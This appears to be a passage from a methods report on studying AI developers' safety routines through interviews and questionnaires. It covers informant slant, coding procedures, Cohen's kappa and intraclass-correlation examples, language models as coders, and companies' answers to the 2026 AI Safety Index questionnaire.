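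Finally, a researcher on another team says ten days because nobody told her otherwise. Her motive isn't self-serving, but when people fill gaps in their knowledge with the official rule, their answers will usually favour the company.

An interviewer who can't tell these cases apart may choose the wrong remedy. A believable promise of anonymity might persuade the release manager to say "four", but it won't help the researcher on the other team, who never knew the answer.

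### Why staff of AI companies may hold back

Homewood and colleagues give psychological, organisational and legal reasons why employees might withhold or alter information when outside reviewers check whether an AI company follows its safety framework. They draw these reasons from research on auditing and on other workplaces, and did not measure candour at AI developers.

The psychological reasons for staying silent are fear of retaliation by managers or colleagues and the belief that speaking up will change nothing. That belief may be a bigger obstacle for academic interviewers than for reviewers. A reviewer's findings usually go to the company's board and management, while an academic article may appear a year later without the company's name. An engineer who wants longer tests has little reason to risk her job for such an article.

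Pay and a shared habit of silence are among the organisational reasons for self-serving answers. Homewood and colleagues cite a study in which employees behaved dishonestly as a group when they stood to gain a collective reward, and suggest that releasing a model or raising the company's market value could be such a reward. This affects how much weight a researcher gives to agreement between interviewees. If three engineers who own shares in their employer all say that a test went as planned, they may agree because they remember the same events or because they have the same interest.

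The legal reasons include the company's liability as well as confidentiality agreements. If a review reveals that a company knew about a potential harm and did not respond appropriately, this may help establish negligence in court. Company lawyers would therefore have good reason to prefer the answer "we follow our framework" to a detailed story about one warning.

These pressures probably differ between developers. Employees have more to lose by being frank if their company is about to go public or is defending a lawsuit over one of its models.

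Homewood and colleagues note that employees may also tell outside reviewers about problems they had not shared with upper management. The researchers recommend that companies hold private interviews that staff can trust to be anonymous, protect whistleblowers, and offer bonuses for compliance. The bonuses could backfire in an interview study, because they give employees a new reason to say they comply.

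### Can interviews show what people do?

Some sociologists doubt that even frank answers are good evidence of conduct. In *Talk Is Cheap*, Jerolmack and Khan (2014) use the term "attitudinal fallacy" for inferring how people behave from what they say. In the 1930s, Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple and visited 251 hotels, restaurants and campgrounds. Only one refused to serve them. When he asked the same businesses six months later whether they would accept a Chinese guest, only one said yes. In a later study by Pager and Quillian, employers' survey answers implied that they would call back 61.7% of black applicants with a criminal record. When such applicants applied, employers called back 14.7%.

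LaPiere asked about a general policy, and Pager and Quillian asked about an imagined applicant. Similar questions for an AI developer would be "Would your safety team stop a dangerous release?" and "Does your company take warnings seriously?" The two studies give researchers good reason not to treat the answers as predictions of behavior. They cast much less doubt on answers to a question such as "Who approved the latest model?", because it concerns a completed act rather than an attitude.

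In another example from *Talk Is Cheap*, factory workers exaggerated how often they attended union meetings. The researcher who had watched them concluded that they were answering a different question, such as how often it was appropriate to attend. Developers asked how often they test the final version of a model could make the same mistake, even though testing is a formal routine.

People's explanations of their conduct can also mislead. Jerolmack and Khan describe a man from Alice Goffman's study in Philadelphia who said he had missed Parents' Day at his son's school because the police had a warrant for his arrest. The warrant was real, but Goffman found that he had stayed away because he couldn't pay the school fees. After paying them, he attended a parent–teacher conference. Similarly, a release manager might truthfully say that a customer was waiting for the model and still leave out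 her main reason for shortening the test.

Jerolmack and Khan prefer ethnography for studying conduct because an ethnographer can compare what people say with what they do. But they accept that interviews can help to reconstruct past events and practices that a researcher cannot observe. A confidential release review is usually both past and closed to observation. They ask researchers who rely on interviews either to say that they are analysing what people claim to do, or to show that such claims predict observed behaviour, as claims about voting do. Researchers do not yet seem to have shown this for accounts of release reviews at AI developers.

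Replies to *Talk Is Cheap* ranged from Cerulo's (2014) *Reassessing the Problem Response to Jerolmack and Khan*, which sought to moderate the critique, to *The "Attitudinal Fallacy" Is a Fallacy* (2014). Tavory's (2020) *Interviews and Inference Making Sense of Interview Data in Qualitative Research* summarises one argument in these replies, that talk is itself a kind of action. This is true of some safety routines. A head of security approves a model by saying "approved" at a release meeting. But her account to an interviewer six months later is a separate act, and it could be wrong. Jerolmack and Khan accept that speech is behaviour but deny that researchers can infer other behaviour from it.

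Lamont and Swidler argue that researchers should choose a method to suit their question, and that interviewing shouldn't be judged only by whether attitudes match behaviour. They mostly use interviews to study how people see themselves and others. Their defence works well for a study of what safety staff consider a serious warning, but it doesn't help a researcher who needs to know whether a test took place.

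Lamont and Swidler make two other points that are more useful for studying routines. Interviews are a quick and fairly cheap way to collect basic facts, even if observation would be more accurate. They also make planned comparisons easier. Lamont, for example, compared French and American men with matching education and occupations. An ethnographer depends more on whom she happens to meet. Lamont and Swidler cite a study that compared a group of white and a group of black young men on one housing project, and ask what its author would have concluded had he met different groups. An observer who spent three months at an AI developer might likewise see only one release, and an unusually hurried one.

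Interviews are better evidence of formal routines than *Talk Is Cheap* might suggest, as long as the questions are about specific things someone has done. They are much weaker evidence of how people behave in meetings. An engineer who says she would object to a risky release may sincerely believe it and still keep quiet when the chief executive is in the room.

### Who the informant thinks is asking

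Answers also depend on whether the informant sees the interviewer as a colleague, a layperson or a critic, and Bogner and Menz add the role of accomplice. In the example of the shortened test, an engineer who sees the interviewer as a colleague might say, "We only got the short slot", and assume the interviewer knows what the long one is. The same engineer might tell a layperson the rule rather than what happened in the latest case, and give a suspected critic only a justification.

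An interviewer whom the engineer sees as an accomplice, or possible ally, may hear about the four days without asking. She might hope that a published study will help her get more time for the next test. That hope makes her more open, but it also gives her a reason to describe this test as worse than it was.

The sociologist Michaela Pfadenhauer, who contributed to *Interviewing Experts*, edited by Bogner, Littig and Menz (2009), recommends that interviewers become "quasi-experts" who know enough about the field for experts to talk to them almost as peers. This seems right for interviews with test engineers, who may not bother to explain a technical problem to someone who cannot follow it. But a well-prepared interviewer must still ask about what a colleague would take for granted, such as whether a "final" model can change after testing.

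*Talk Is Cheap* describes a case in which informants' view of the researcher clearly affected what they told him. When the sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh began his research in a public housing project, many people gave him disingenuous accounts. Over time, they came to see his research as a way of getting by, similar to their own. They began to trade information for favours he might do them, and he later confirmed what they told him. An interviewer who has an hour with each person shouldn't expect the same change, because Venkatesh spent far longer with his informants.

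A researcher who used to work at developer A and has criticised developer B in print may seem like an ally to staff at A and a critic to staff at B. She will probably get franker answers at A, even if she asks the same questions at both companies. She can introduce herself in the same words everywhere and end each interview by asking what the informant expects the study to be used for. She can't use these answers to correct the scores, but she may learn from them that staff at the two companies saw her differently.

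### How well the countermeasures work

When interviewees recite the rule, the best remedy is to ask for the latest real case. In her research on how Americans talk about love, Swidler similarly asked for examples when people generalised, and she sometimes challenged their reasoning more aggressively than standard advice recommends. But she wanted to learn which arguments people could draw on, and did not test whether examples make answers more accurate.

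Informants asked about a real case can still conceal things or remember their own part too favorably, as Mike's excuse about a real event shows. Asking about a real case also can't help informants who were not involved in it. An interviewer should therefore give more weight to what an informant says happened than to the reasons she gives for it. "On what date did you receive the final version?" is a better question than "Why was the test so short?", which also reveals what the interviewer suspects.

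Interviewers can also counter self-serving answers by asking about work the informant has published, as Alvarado Garcia and colleagues did with 22 red-teaming practitioners, twelve of whom had created their own datasets. An interviewer looking at a dataset can ask why it contains one kind of attack and not another, which is harder to answer with a general statement about good practice.

The team did not interview a second group without using publications, so nobody can say how much the method improved recall. The method may also work less well at AI developers. Fifteen of the 22 participants were PhD students, who are used to discussing the limitations of their papers in public. An engineer at a developer may have written one paragraph of a published safety report that lawyers then edited. The interviewer can still ask her which version of the model that paragraph describes and when her team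 finished testing it. But if one developer publishes much more than another, its staff will face more precise questions and may have to admit more problems.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also asked participants about challenges and limitations, and some answered frankly. One said that most entries in a widely used dataset of more than 100 harmful actions merely reworded the same action. Another conceded that nobody could ever call a collection of attacks representative, because people would always invent new ones. But a third thought their own team "did a good job" of covering different cases. A few remarks can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that interviewers should check whose failures an informant is describing. A test engineer may talk freely about a bad tool her company bought but never mention a test her own team skipped.

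Asking informants what failed helps researchers learn how a routine breaks down, but it is a poor way to score companies. An informant who feels safe may list five failures while a nervous one says only that testers always want more time, so the scores would measure candour. To compare companies, it is better to ask every informant whether a specific event happened, such as managers shortening a planned test before the latest release.

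Interviewing people in different roles separately is the best remedy when someone honestly doesn't know the answer, since the engineer knows how long she had even if the release manager never asked. Separate interviews can also expose concealment. If the manager says ten days and the engineer says four, the researcher can go back to both and ask which version of the model they meant, without revealing what the other person said. The researcher should hold the interviews close together so that colleagues have little time to compare notes.

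Agreement is harder to interpret than disagreement, because two interviewees who both say testing took ten days may remember the same test or be reciting the same rule. The researcher can ask each for details the rule doesn't contain, such as the day testing began and what the testers had to leave out. She should still not count matching answers as independent if both people have heard the same company briefing.

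Former employees may be more forthcoming than current ones, but someone who left after losing an argument about testing may remember every test as rushed. To check for this, an interviewer can ask about routines unrelated to the dispute and see whether the account is equally bleak. Interviewing both an angry former employee and a loyal current one may not cancel out their biases, because one may exaggerate much more than the other.

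### When the more candid company loses

The effect of self-serving answers on a comparison is easiest to see in a simple model:

reported score = true score + company slant + individual error

The true score is the score a researcher would give a company's routines if she knew exactly what happened. Company slant is how much a company's informants overstate that score on average. Individual error is anything else that makes one person's account too high or too low, such as a poor memory for dates. It averages out to zero over many informants.

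Suppose a researcher scores six routines at each of two developers from 0 to 4 and averages the scores. Developer A's true average is 2, but its staff overstate it by 1.5, so she records 3.5. Developer B's true average is 3, and its staff don't overstate it, so she records 3. Assuming no individual error, she ranks A above B although B has the better routines.

| Situation | A's reported score (true score 2) | B's reported score (true score 3) | Company that comes out ahead |
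|---|---|---|---|
| A's slant is 1.5 and B's is 0 | 3.5 | 3 | A |
| Both have a slant of 1 | 3 | 4 | B |
| A's slant falls to 0.75 and B's stays at 0 | 2.75 | 3 | B |

The researcher gets the order wrong only if A's slant exceeds B's by more than the true difference of one point. Countermeasures can therefore correct the ranking without removing all of the slant, as in the last row. But the researcher can't tell from the scores alone which row describes her case, because a reported 3.5 could come from an excellent company with honest staff.

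Interviewing more people at each company reduces individual error but not slant. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 1, the average of four independent accounts has a standard deviation of 0.5, and with sixteen accounts this falls to 0.25. Company A's slant would still be 1.5, so the larger study would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong ranking.

Asking every interviewee the same questions doesn't remove self-serving bias. Staff at one company may flatter their employer more than staff at another because they own more valuable shares or are more afraid of their managers, and a standard script doesn't change those motives.

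Both sides of the dispute over interviewing cite cases in which one group misreports more than another, or in a different direction. Jerolmack and Khan cite research in which Americans reported going to church about twice as often as they did, while Europeans did not overstate their attendance. Comparing the two by survey alone would overestimate how much more religious Americans are in practice. Lamont and Swidler mention research in Africa in which women exaggerated their poverty and men exaggerated their wealth. Nobody has measured a comparable difference between AI developers.

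Candour can hurt a company's ranking even more than a rival's self-flattering answers do. If B encourages its engineers to dwell on what went wrong, they may understate their routines by half a point, and B's score falls to 2.5, a full point below A's. Once developers know that someone will publish a ranking, the easiest way for B to catch up is to coach its staff rather than improve its tests.

A researcher can see how uncertain her ranking of companies is by comparing the scores that current and former employees give. For example, current staff might give company A 3.5 and former staff 1.5. If she has good reason to think that current staff flatter the company and former staff run it down, the true score lies between the two. If company B's scores from the same two groups are 3 and 2.5, the ranges overlap and she shouldn't rank the two companies.

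Without such a range, she can at least publish how large a difference in slant would overturn her result. In the first example, A leads B by half a point on an average of six routines, so three answers that each overstate a routine by one level would account for the whole lead.

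## Coding answers and measuring agreement

Suppose a researcher asks an evaluation engineer how a new model last came into wide use inside her company. The engineer answers:

"Training finished on a Monday, and we had the hacking results by Thursday. I sent a summary to the head of research, and she said yes the next morning. There's a policy that somebody has to sign off. I don't think it covers the tests. We just do them. Security could have complained, I suppose, but nobody here likes holding things up when everyone's waiting for the model."

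To compare this answer with another developer's, the researcher has to decide which parts matter and what to call them. Two procedures from German sociology would treat the answer quite differently.

### From transcript to theory in six steps

Meuser and Nagel (1989), in *Experteninterviews*, developed their procedure in studies with 20 to 30 interviews each. They begin by transcribing the recording, without noting pauses or tone of voice, because they are interested in knowledge that experts share. If an interview went badly, they transcribe only the parts that bear on the topic. This saves time but is risky when comparing companies. An interview with a guarded informant can easily look like one that went badly, so her company would end up with less transcribed text than its rivals.

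The second step is to paraphrase the interview in the order the informant spoke, without omitting, adding or distorting anything. Summarising the engineer's answer as "The company approves models after safety testing" would turn a single case into a rule and drop her doubt about what the policy covers. Meuser and Nagel count such hasty classification among the most common mistakes.

Third, the researcher gives each passage one or more headings that stay close to the informant's words. The engineer's answer might get the headings "somebody has to sign off", "we just do them" and "holding things up". Fourth, the researcher collects passages on the same topic from all the interviews, gives them common headings and checks the headings against the transcripts. She also notes which informants said nothing about a topic.

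Sometimes one informant's phrase expresses a view that all the informants share. Meuser interviewed heads of administration about a guideline for advancing women in the public service. They all wanted their offices to run smoothly, and one of them kept saying that the shop has to keep running. In the fifth step, conceptualisation, this phrase became a sociological concept, the priority of keeping the administration functioning. The sixth step, generalisation, connects such concepts in a theory. Meuser interpreted this priority, together with the administrators' room for discretion and their established selection criteria, as part of an organisational culture that also shaped decisions unrelated to the guideline.

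If engineers at several developers said that nobody likes holding things up, a researcher could use Meuser and Nagel's procedure to develop a theory of why safety staff do not use their powers. The procedure is less suitable for finding out which developers give them those powers. Meuser and Nagel rely largely on the experts' shared institutional setting to make their interviews comparable, and rival developers do not share one. They also concede that when experts only supply facts, a partly standardised interview may be better and a written questionnaire would do just as well.

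### Extraction into prepared categories

Gläser and Laudel (2013), in *Life With and Without Coding*, derive their categories from theory before they analyse the transcripts. Each category has several dimensions, including when an event took place and any causes or effects the informant reports. They read one paragraph at a time and enter any relevant information in a table as short statements, a process they call extraction. An extracted entry records who approved what, whereas a code such as "approval" only indicates that a passage is about approval.

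For the engineer's answer, the category could be "approval of wide internal use".

| Dimension | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Latest new model, four days after training ended |
| Who approved | Head of research |
| Evidence available beforehand | Engineer had sent her a summary of the hacking test |
| Written rule | Someone must sign off; she thinks the rule doesn't cover tests |
| Power to stop wide use | Security could object; unclear whether it could stop the model |
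| Reported reason for not objecting | Colleagues were waiting for the model |
| Source | Interview 7, paragraph 12 |

The researcher sorts the table entries from all interviews and merges those with the same meaning. If one interviewee says that a company's policy doesn't require tests, a manager at the same company says that it does, and the transcripts don't show who is right, she keeps both entries and marks the contradiction. She can use each entry's paragraph number to find the original words in the transcript, and she archives the first version of the table so that she can undo any step.

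Extraction suits a fixed question sequence better than Meuser and Nagel's procedure does, because the researcher already decided what to compare when writing the questions. Each question supplies a category or dimension under which the researcher can code every informant's answer, or code a missing answer as "may not say" or another kind. Meuser and Nagel's steps are more useful for the stories that informants tell after the fixed questions. Gläser and Laudel recommend extraction only for analyzing what people said, not how they said it.

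Some researchers add new categories at any point but never delete the original ones, so that they don't drop a theory as soon as one passage contradicts it. When comparing companies, a researcher who adds a category after the ninth interview has to reread the first eight transcripts. If they don't mention the safeguard it covers, she can't conclude that those companies lack it, because she never asked about it.

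Gläser and Laudel also reject measures of agreement between coders, which they call an "unnecessary heritage" of quantitative content analysis. Researchers who want such measures usually fix their categories after a trial run, and then have no good way to handle surprises in the remaining transcripts. Gläser and Laudel also object to tables that reduce answers to "yes" or "no", because these standardise meaning too early.

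Their objection is persuasive for their own aim of discovering causal mechanisms. But a researcher who reports that one developer scores 3 and another 2 has already standardised the answers, and readers need to know whether another coder would have given the same scores. She can keep the categories open while extracting information from the interviews, then score the answers with a fixed codebook, a list of codes with rules for applying them. Goldberg and Hildebrandt say that the codes must cover every relevant passage and be clearly distinct. They also warn that researchers may choose categories that fit their hypotheses, and suggest deliberately looking for passages that don't fit.

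The engineer's answer shows why the codebook needs detailed rules. On the 0-to-4 grid for approving wide internal use, a case reaches level 2 if the approver saw test results beforehand. The engineer sent a summary but didn't say whether the head of research read it, so one coder could reasonably score the answer 1 and another 2.

### Agreement between coders

Suppose two coders independently read 40 answers about whether a written rule required a safety test. They have already set aside the missing answers.

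| | Coder 2: required | Coder 2: not required |
|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: required | 18 | 6 |
| Coder 1: not required | 4 | 12 |

The coders agree on 30 of the 40 answers, so their observed agreement is 0.75. But they would have agreed on some answers even if they had assigned the codes at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement.

Coder 1 chose "required" for 24 answers (60%), and coder 2 chose it for 22 (55%). If they had used the codes at these rates without reading the answers, both would have chosen "required" for 33% of answers (0.60 × 0.55) and "not required" for 18% (0.40 × 0.45). The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.51.

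kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The coders here achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Their codes are a poor basis for statements about individual companies, since the code for one answer in four depends on which coder read it.

The coders should look at the ten disputed answers to find out why they disagreed. Perhaps several informants said "you have to run the test", which could refer to a written rule or to what a manager expects. The codebook could then restrict "required" to answers that mention a written rule. The coders should try the revised definition on answers they haven't discussed, because they might remember what they decided on the old ones.

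Kappa also depends on how common each code is. Suppose both coders had chosen "required" for 29 answers and "not required" for one, and had disagreed on the other ten, with each coder choosing "required" for five of them. They would still agree on 30 answers, but kappa would be only 0.02, because two coders who each choose "required" 85% of the time will usually agree by chance. A researcher should therefore publish the table of both coders' codes along with kappa.

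The researcher also needs to check which developers the disputed answers concern. If eight of ten disputed answers concern one developer, that developer's result may depend largely on who coded the answers, even if the coders agree well about the others. Removing company names from the transcripts and shuffling the transcripts before coding makes it harder for coders to favour a company they admire.

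### Agreement between informants

Two coders may code the engineer's answer identically even if her manager would have described the same approval differently. A researcher can measure agreement between colleagues' accounts with the intraclass correlation, which compares differences between companies with differences between colleagues at the same company. For example, the researcher could interview three people at each of four developers and score each account from 0 to 4.

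| Developer | Scores from three informants | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 3, 3 | 3.33 |
| B | 2, 3, 2 | 2.33 |
| C | 1, 2, 3 | 2.00 |
| D | 3, 1, 2 | 2.00 |

The one-way version of the intraclass correlation treats the informants at a company as interchangeable. The researcher first calculates how far each company's mean is from the overall mean of 2.42. She squares these four distances, adds them up, multiplies the sum by three (the number of informants per company), and divides by three (the number of companies minus one). The result, 1.19, is the between-company mean square.

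Next, she squares the distance of each informant's score from their company's mean and adds the twelve squares. She divides the sum by eight, the number of informants minus the number of companies. This gives a within-company mean square of 0.67.

reliability of one informant = (1.19 − 0.67) / (1.19 + 2 × 0.67) = 0.21

reliability of the mean of three = (1.19 − 0.67) / 1.19 = 0.44

Only about a fifth of the variation between individual scores comes from differences between the companies, and the rest comes from colleagues giving different accounts. Averaging three accounts from each company helps, but more than half of the variation between the averages would still come from the choice of informants.

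The same data give an estimate of how many informants the researcher would need. If *r* is the reliability of one informant, the reliability of the mean of *n* informants is:

*n* × *r* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* at 0.21, she would need 16 informants per developer to reach 0.8, a common target. For four developers, that means 64 interviews, which would take more than 400 invitations if people accepted at the same low rate as the AI researchers Field and colleagues invited. Many developers will not have 16 people who know how the company approved its latest model.

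The estimate is also very rough because it comes from only four companies. By a standard statistical test, differences at least this large would appear in more than a fifth of such studies even if the companies did not differ at all. The researcher might therefore need far more than 16 informants, or there might be no difference to find.

Better questions may improve reliability with less work than extra interviews. For example, two colleagues who were present at an approval are more likely to agree about who signed it than about how carefully that person read the evidence. If the researcher interviews an engineer, a manager and a policy author at every company, she can also use a two-way intraclass correlation to separate differences between roles from other disagreement.

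High agreement doesn't mean the accounts are true. Meuser and Nagel argue that experts who expect a researcher to interview their colleagues too are more likely to keep quiet than to lie. That is plausible if informants don't know what the others will say, but a company can remove that uncertainty by briefing them all.

Suppose developer D does this, and its three informants' accounts all score 4 instead of 3, 1 and 2. The between-company mean square rises to 2.53, the within-company mean square falls to 0.42, and the reliability of the mean of three informants' scores rises from 0.44 to 0.84. The researcher would conclude that three informants per company are enough, and D would move from joint last place to first although its routine hasn't changed.

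The formula treats D's shared slant as a real difference between companies. Goldberg and Hildebrandt warn that distortions rarely cancel out across interviews, because they usually depend on the question and many studies have too few interviews for even random errors to cancel. The intraclass correlation can show that colleagues disagree, but it can't detect a mistake or lie they share.

Meuser and Nagel use comparisons between colleagues more cautiously. Where the accounts conflict, they avoid generalising too far and don't try to decide which expert is right. By that standard, the researcher could say that A probably has a stricter routine than C or D, but she should not rank B, C and D.

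### Language models as coders

In their study of automated AI research, Field and colleagues divided the coding between a person and a language model. The first author read the transcripts and developed codes from recurring ideas, such as the expectation that companies would keep their best models internal to preserve a competitive advantage. The team acknowledges that it did not calculate agreement between coders, because nobody else coded the transcripts for these ideas. The study reports that 12 transcripts mention competitive advantage, but readers can't tell whether another person would have reached the same count.

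The team used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to code the anonymised transcripts for the charts that sort participants by their views. Claude received each transcript in a separate session. In the published example prompt, the team instructed Claude to find every passage about whether companies would release models capable of AI research, copy the relevant quotes and choose one of four codes: no clear position, expects internal use, uncertain, or expects public release. Claude also had to indicate whether the participant had stated the position explicitly or only implied it.

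Copying out quotes is a good precaution because a person can check them against the transcript. Separate sessions prevent one participant's answers from affecting how the model codes the next participant's. But the study reports no comparison between Claude's codes and a person's, so Claude's accuracy on these transcripts is unknown.

Another weakness is that the prompt includes the participant's affiliation (frontier developer, academia or elsewhere). One of the study's main findings is that academics and researchers at frontier developers think differently about automated AI research. The model may classify an ambiguous answer as more sceptical if the prompt labels it as a professor's. The divide may well be real, since participants described it themselves, but the team could have ruled out this bias as an explanation by withholding the affiliation. For the same reason, a researcher comparing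 developers should not tell a model which company a transcript comes from.

To check how accurately a model codes answers, a researcher can have two people independently code a sample, settle their disagreements and compare the result with the model's codes. The sample should include enough answers from every developer, because the model can match the human codes well overall and still make serious errors on one developer's answers.

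Suppose the sample contains 40 answers from each of two developers, A and B. The human coders classify 26 of A's answers and 30 of B's as "required". The model agrees with them on 72 of the 80 answers, and kappa is 0.78, far higher than in the earlier example with two human coders. But the eight answers it gets wrong are all from B, whose staff refer to the written rule by an internal nickname that the model doesn't recognise. It classifies all eight as "not required", so B's total falls from 30 to 22, below A's 26.

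Running the same model again may not reveal the problem, since it will probably misinterpret the nickname again. A second model could make the same mistake if it is given no more information than the first. People who know what the nickname means could correct the codebook, but they would then have to test the model on new answers from B.

A capable model can probably apply a clear rule to thousands of short answers more consistently than a tired research assistant. An interview study of a few developers produces far fewer answers, so the model saves less time. With 64 interviews, it makes more sense for people to code the answers and use the model to look for passages they missed.

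### Before a model reads a transcript

The engineer's employer could recognise her from the dates and the summary she sent, even without her name. If she works at Anthropic and the researcher uploads her answer to Claude through Anthropic's own service, the text goes to her employer's computers. Even if nobody there reads it, she may have agreed to the interview only because she thought her employer would never receive it.

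Nothing in the study by Field and colleagues suggests that anyone at Anthropic read the transcripts, although some participants worked there. But the consent script in the appendix covers recording, transcription, anonymisation and deletion without mentioning analysis by a language model. Participants in a study of safety routines should know before the interview which model will process their answers and who operates it.

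The researcher also has to find out whether the operator stores the text and for how long, whether its employees can read it, and whether it may train models on it. If she has promised to delete the transcripts, she can't keep that promise while the operator retains a copy. A transcript about hacking tests might also trigger an automatic filter and be sent to a human reviewer.

If some informants object to having a model code their answers, the researcher should have people code everyone's answers. Otherwise, if most of the objections came from one developer, people would code that company's answers and a model would code its rivals', and differences between how people and the model code could be mistaken for differences between the companies' safety routines.

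The safest option for confidentiality is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run on the researcher's own computer without an internet connection. This setup doesn't remove the conflict of interest if the model's maker is one of the companies in the study. Even if Claude coded Anthropic's answers fairly, a rival that was rated worse would have reason to object, and outsiders couldn't check the codes without the confidential transcripts. A researcher should therefore choose a model from a company she isn't studying.

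The same precautions apply to recording and transcription. Field and colleagues recorded their interviews on Google Meet, and participants included staff of Google DeepMind and its competitors. They transcribed the recordings with either the transcription service Otter.AI or a private copy of OpenAI's Whisper. A private copy of Whisper can keep recordings away from OpenAI, but a Google Meet call passes through Google's systems before the researcher has removed any names.

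## What happened when AI developers were sent the same questions

Since 2025, at least three projects have each collected rival AI developers' answers to a common set of questions about safety. The Future of Life Institute, METR and the OECD collected these answers in writing instead of through interviews, so each company decided who wrote its answers and what to leave out. The Future of Life Institute told companies that it would publish everything they wrote. METR let them keep confidential details unpublished, and the OECD published long reports in the companies' own words.

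### Thirty-four questions with published answers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine AI companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, sends companies a questionnaire to fill gaps in what they have made public. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai returned the summer 2026 questionnaire. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered in 2025.

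Most of the 34 questions were multiple choice. Sixteen were about whistleblowing, six about outside testing before a model's release, three about internal deployment, and nine about safety frameworks, research teams and emergency plans. Companies could skip any question that was difficult or inconvenient. The institute asked them not to share confidential information because it planned to publish the answers in full. This probably explains why so many answers consist largely of links to documents the companies had already published.

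Two of the items are easy to set side by side.

| Company | State of its safety framework | Outside testing before release | Testers it named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Published and fully implemented | Yes | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis |
| Anthropic | Published and substantially implemented | Yes | UK AI Security Institute, with links to other documents |
| Meta | Published and substantially implemented | Yes | Eight organisations, including Apollo Research and Irregular |
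| OpenAI | Published, implementation in progress | Yes | US and UK government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and others |
| Z.ai | None published | No | None |

The companies' answers about frameworks are hard to compare because each company judged itself against its own framework, and a framework that requires little is easier to implement in full. Google DeepMind reported the most complete implementation, but it qualified its answer, saying that it had implemented what its policy and the risks it had detected required. Companies that chose "substantially implemented" were supposed to say what was still missing, but neither Anthropic nor Meta listed anything. OpenAI may simply have used a stricter standard for calling something implemented. The institute's reviewers, who graded the content of the frameworks, gave OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C.

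The four companies that answered "yes" on outside testing didn't all mean the same thing either. The institute had asked about independent organisations, meaning ones with no financial or governance ties to the company. In reply to a follow-up question, OpenAI listed only METR and the two government institutes as having no financial ties to it, and METR had not evaluated GPT-5.5, the model in question. Google DeepMind said it pays its testers, though never for reaching a particular conclusion. Under a strict reading of the institute's definition, OpenAI had two independent testers and Google DeepMind perhaps none.

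The number of testers a company names is not a good measure of how much testing took place. Anthropic named one and referred readers to its published reports for the rest. Meta named eight, including firms that helped with threat modelling and experiment design.

Z.ai's answers also show how a change in wording can look like a change in practice. In 2025, when it was called Zhipu AI, it told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned outside testing, but explained that it *intended* to share its model with certain organisations, which it preferred not to name. It also reported that a tester had access for more than three weeks, so the future tense may have been a mistake in English. A year later it answered "no". The ticked boxes alone suggest that Z.ai had stopped, though testing may not have begun in 2025. An interviewer could have asked whether anyone had tested the model yet.

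### Answers that were too good, too vague or in the wrong column

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta answered the whistleblowing questions in detail, while Google DeepMind and Z.ai said nothing had changed since the previous year and skipped the section. One question asked how independently the people who receive whistleblowers' reports can investigate them. The institute offered three answers in ascending order of independence, and all three companies chose the last. They may have equally strong arrangements, but the best answer was obvious from the list, so their choices are weak evidence that they do.

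Another question was whether the company's policy protects employees who take a concern to outsiders such as regulators, journalists or civil society groups. OpenAI ticked "full" protection and added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies that enforce the law. A researcher who counted only the ticks would credit OpenAI with protecting employees who talk to journalists, though the note doesn't mention that protection.

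A company can answer some questions better than an interviewee can. OpenAI said its confidentiality clauses could affect some forms of public disclosure but exempt reports made inside the company or to a regulator. In an interview, an engineer could say only what she believed her contract allowed. A researcher planning interviews at OpenAI could show interviewees this answer before asking what they feel free to discuss.

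The questions on internal deployment produced the least comparable answers, even though the institute defined its terms. Broad deployment meant that many teams within the company had access to the model for normal use. When asked what level of safety testing it requires before broad deployment, OpenAI chose "other". It explained why a model with strong hacking skills could be dangerous inside the company and described how it monitors coding agents, but did not say which tests must be finished first. It referred back to this answer when asked about safeguards. Another company chose a prepared option, saying that it has formal rules for internal deployment that are less strict than those for public release. An interviewer with a scripted probe could have asked OpenAI which test has to be finished before many teams get the model.

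The published table also seems to contain a copying error. Under a question about whether the company released the same version of its model that it had tested, OpenAI's column contains remarks about 3.1 Pro, a Google model. The same remarks appear in Google DeepMind's column, so it is unclear what OpenAI answered. The questionnaire also listed models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer ones had replaced by the time companies replied, so the companies answered about the newer models. Readers can spot these problems only because the institute published the whole questionnaire.

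### How reviewers used answers and silence

The institute combined the companies' answers with public evidence in grading sheets for six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best. They decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence, whereas Bloom and Van Reenen's interviewers scored each factory practice on a written grid. Readers can see what a company wrote and which grade it received, but not how much the answer affected the grade. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify the companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

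Returning the questionnaire is one of ten indicators for information sharing, so not responding can lower a company's grade. The results show little sign of a penalty. Z.ai returned the questionnaire and received a D for information sharing, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which did not. In risk assessment, Z.ai received an F after answering that it had commissioned no outside tests, while xAI received a D-. Reviewers considered a lot of other evidence, so these grades do not show that Z.ai would have done better by not responding, but they give companies with unflattering answers little reason to respond.

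Companies can also be criticised for answering directly. OpenAI said it had no written policy of notifying an outside authority when tests show that a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. The institute recommended that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities. Google DeepMind quoted a passage from its framework saying that it aims to share relevant information with governments where this will help safety. That passage doesn't require notification either, but the institute's main recommendations for Google DeepMind don't mention it.

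A blank answer from a company that returned the questionnaire is even harder to interpret. The institute notes that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It offered "prefer not to answer" as an option in the whistleblowing section. Adding that option to every question, along with "don't know" and "confidential", would take almost no effort.

### METR's confidential round

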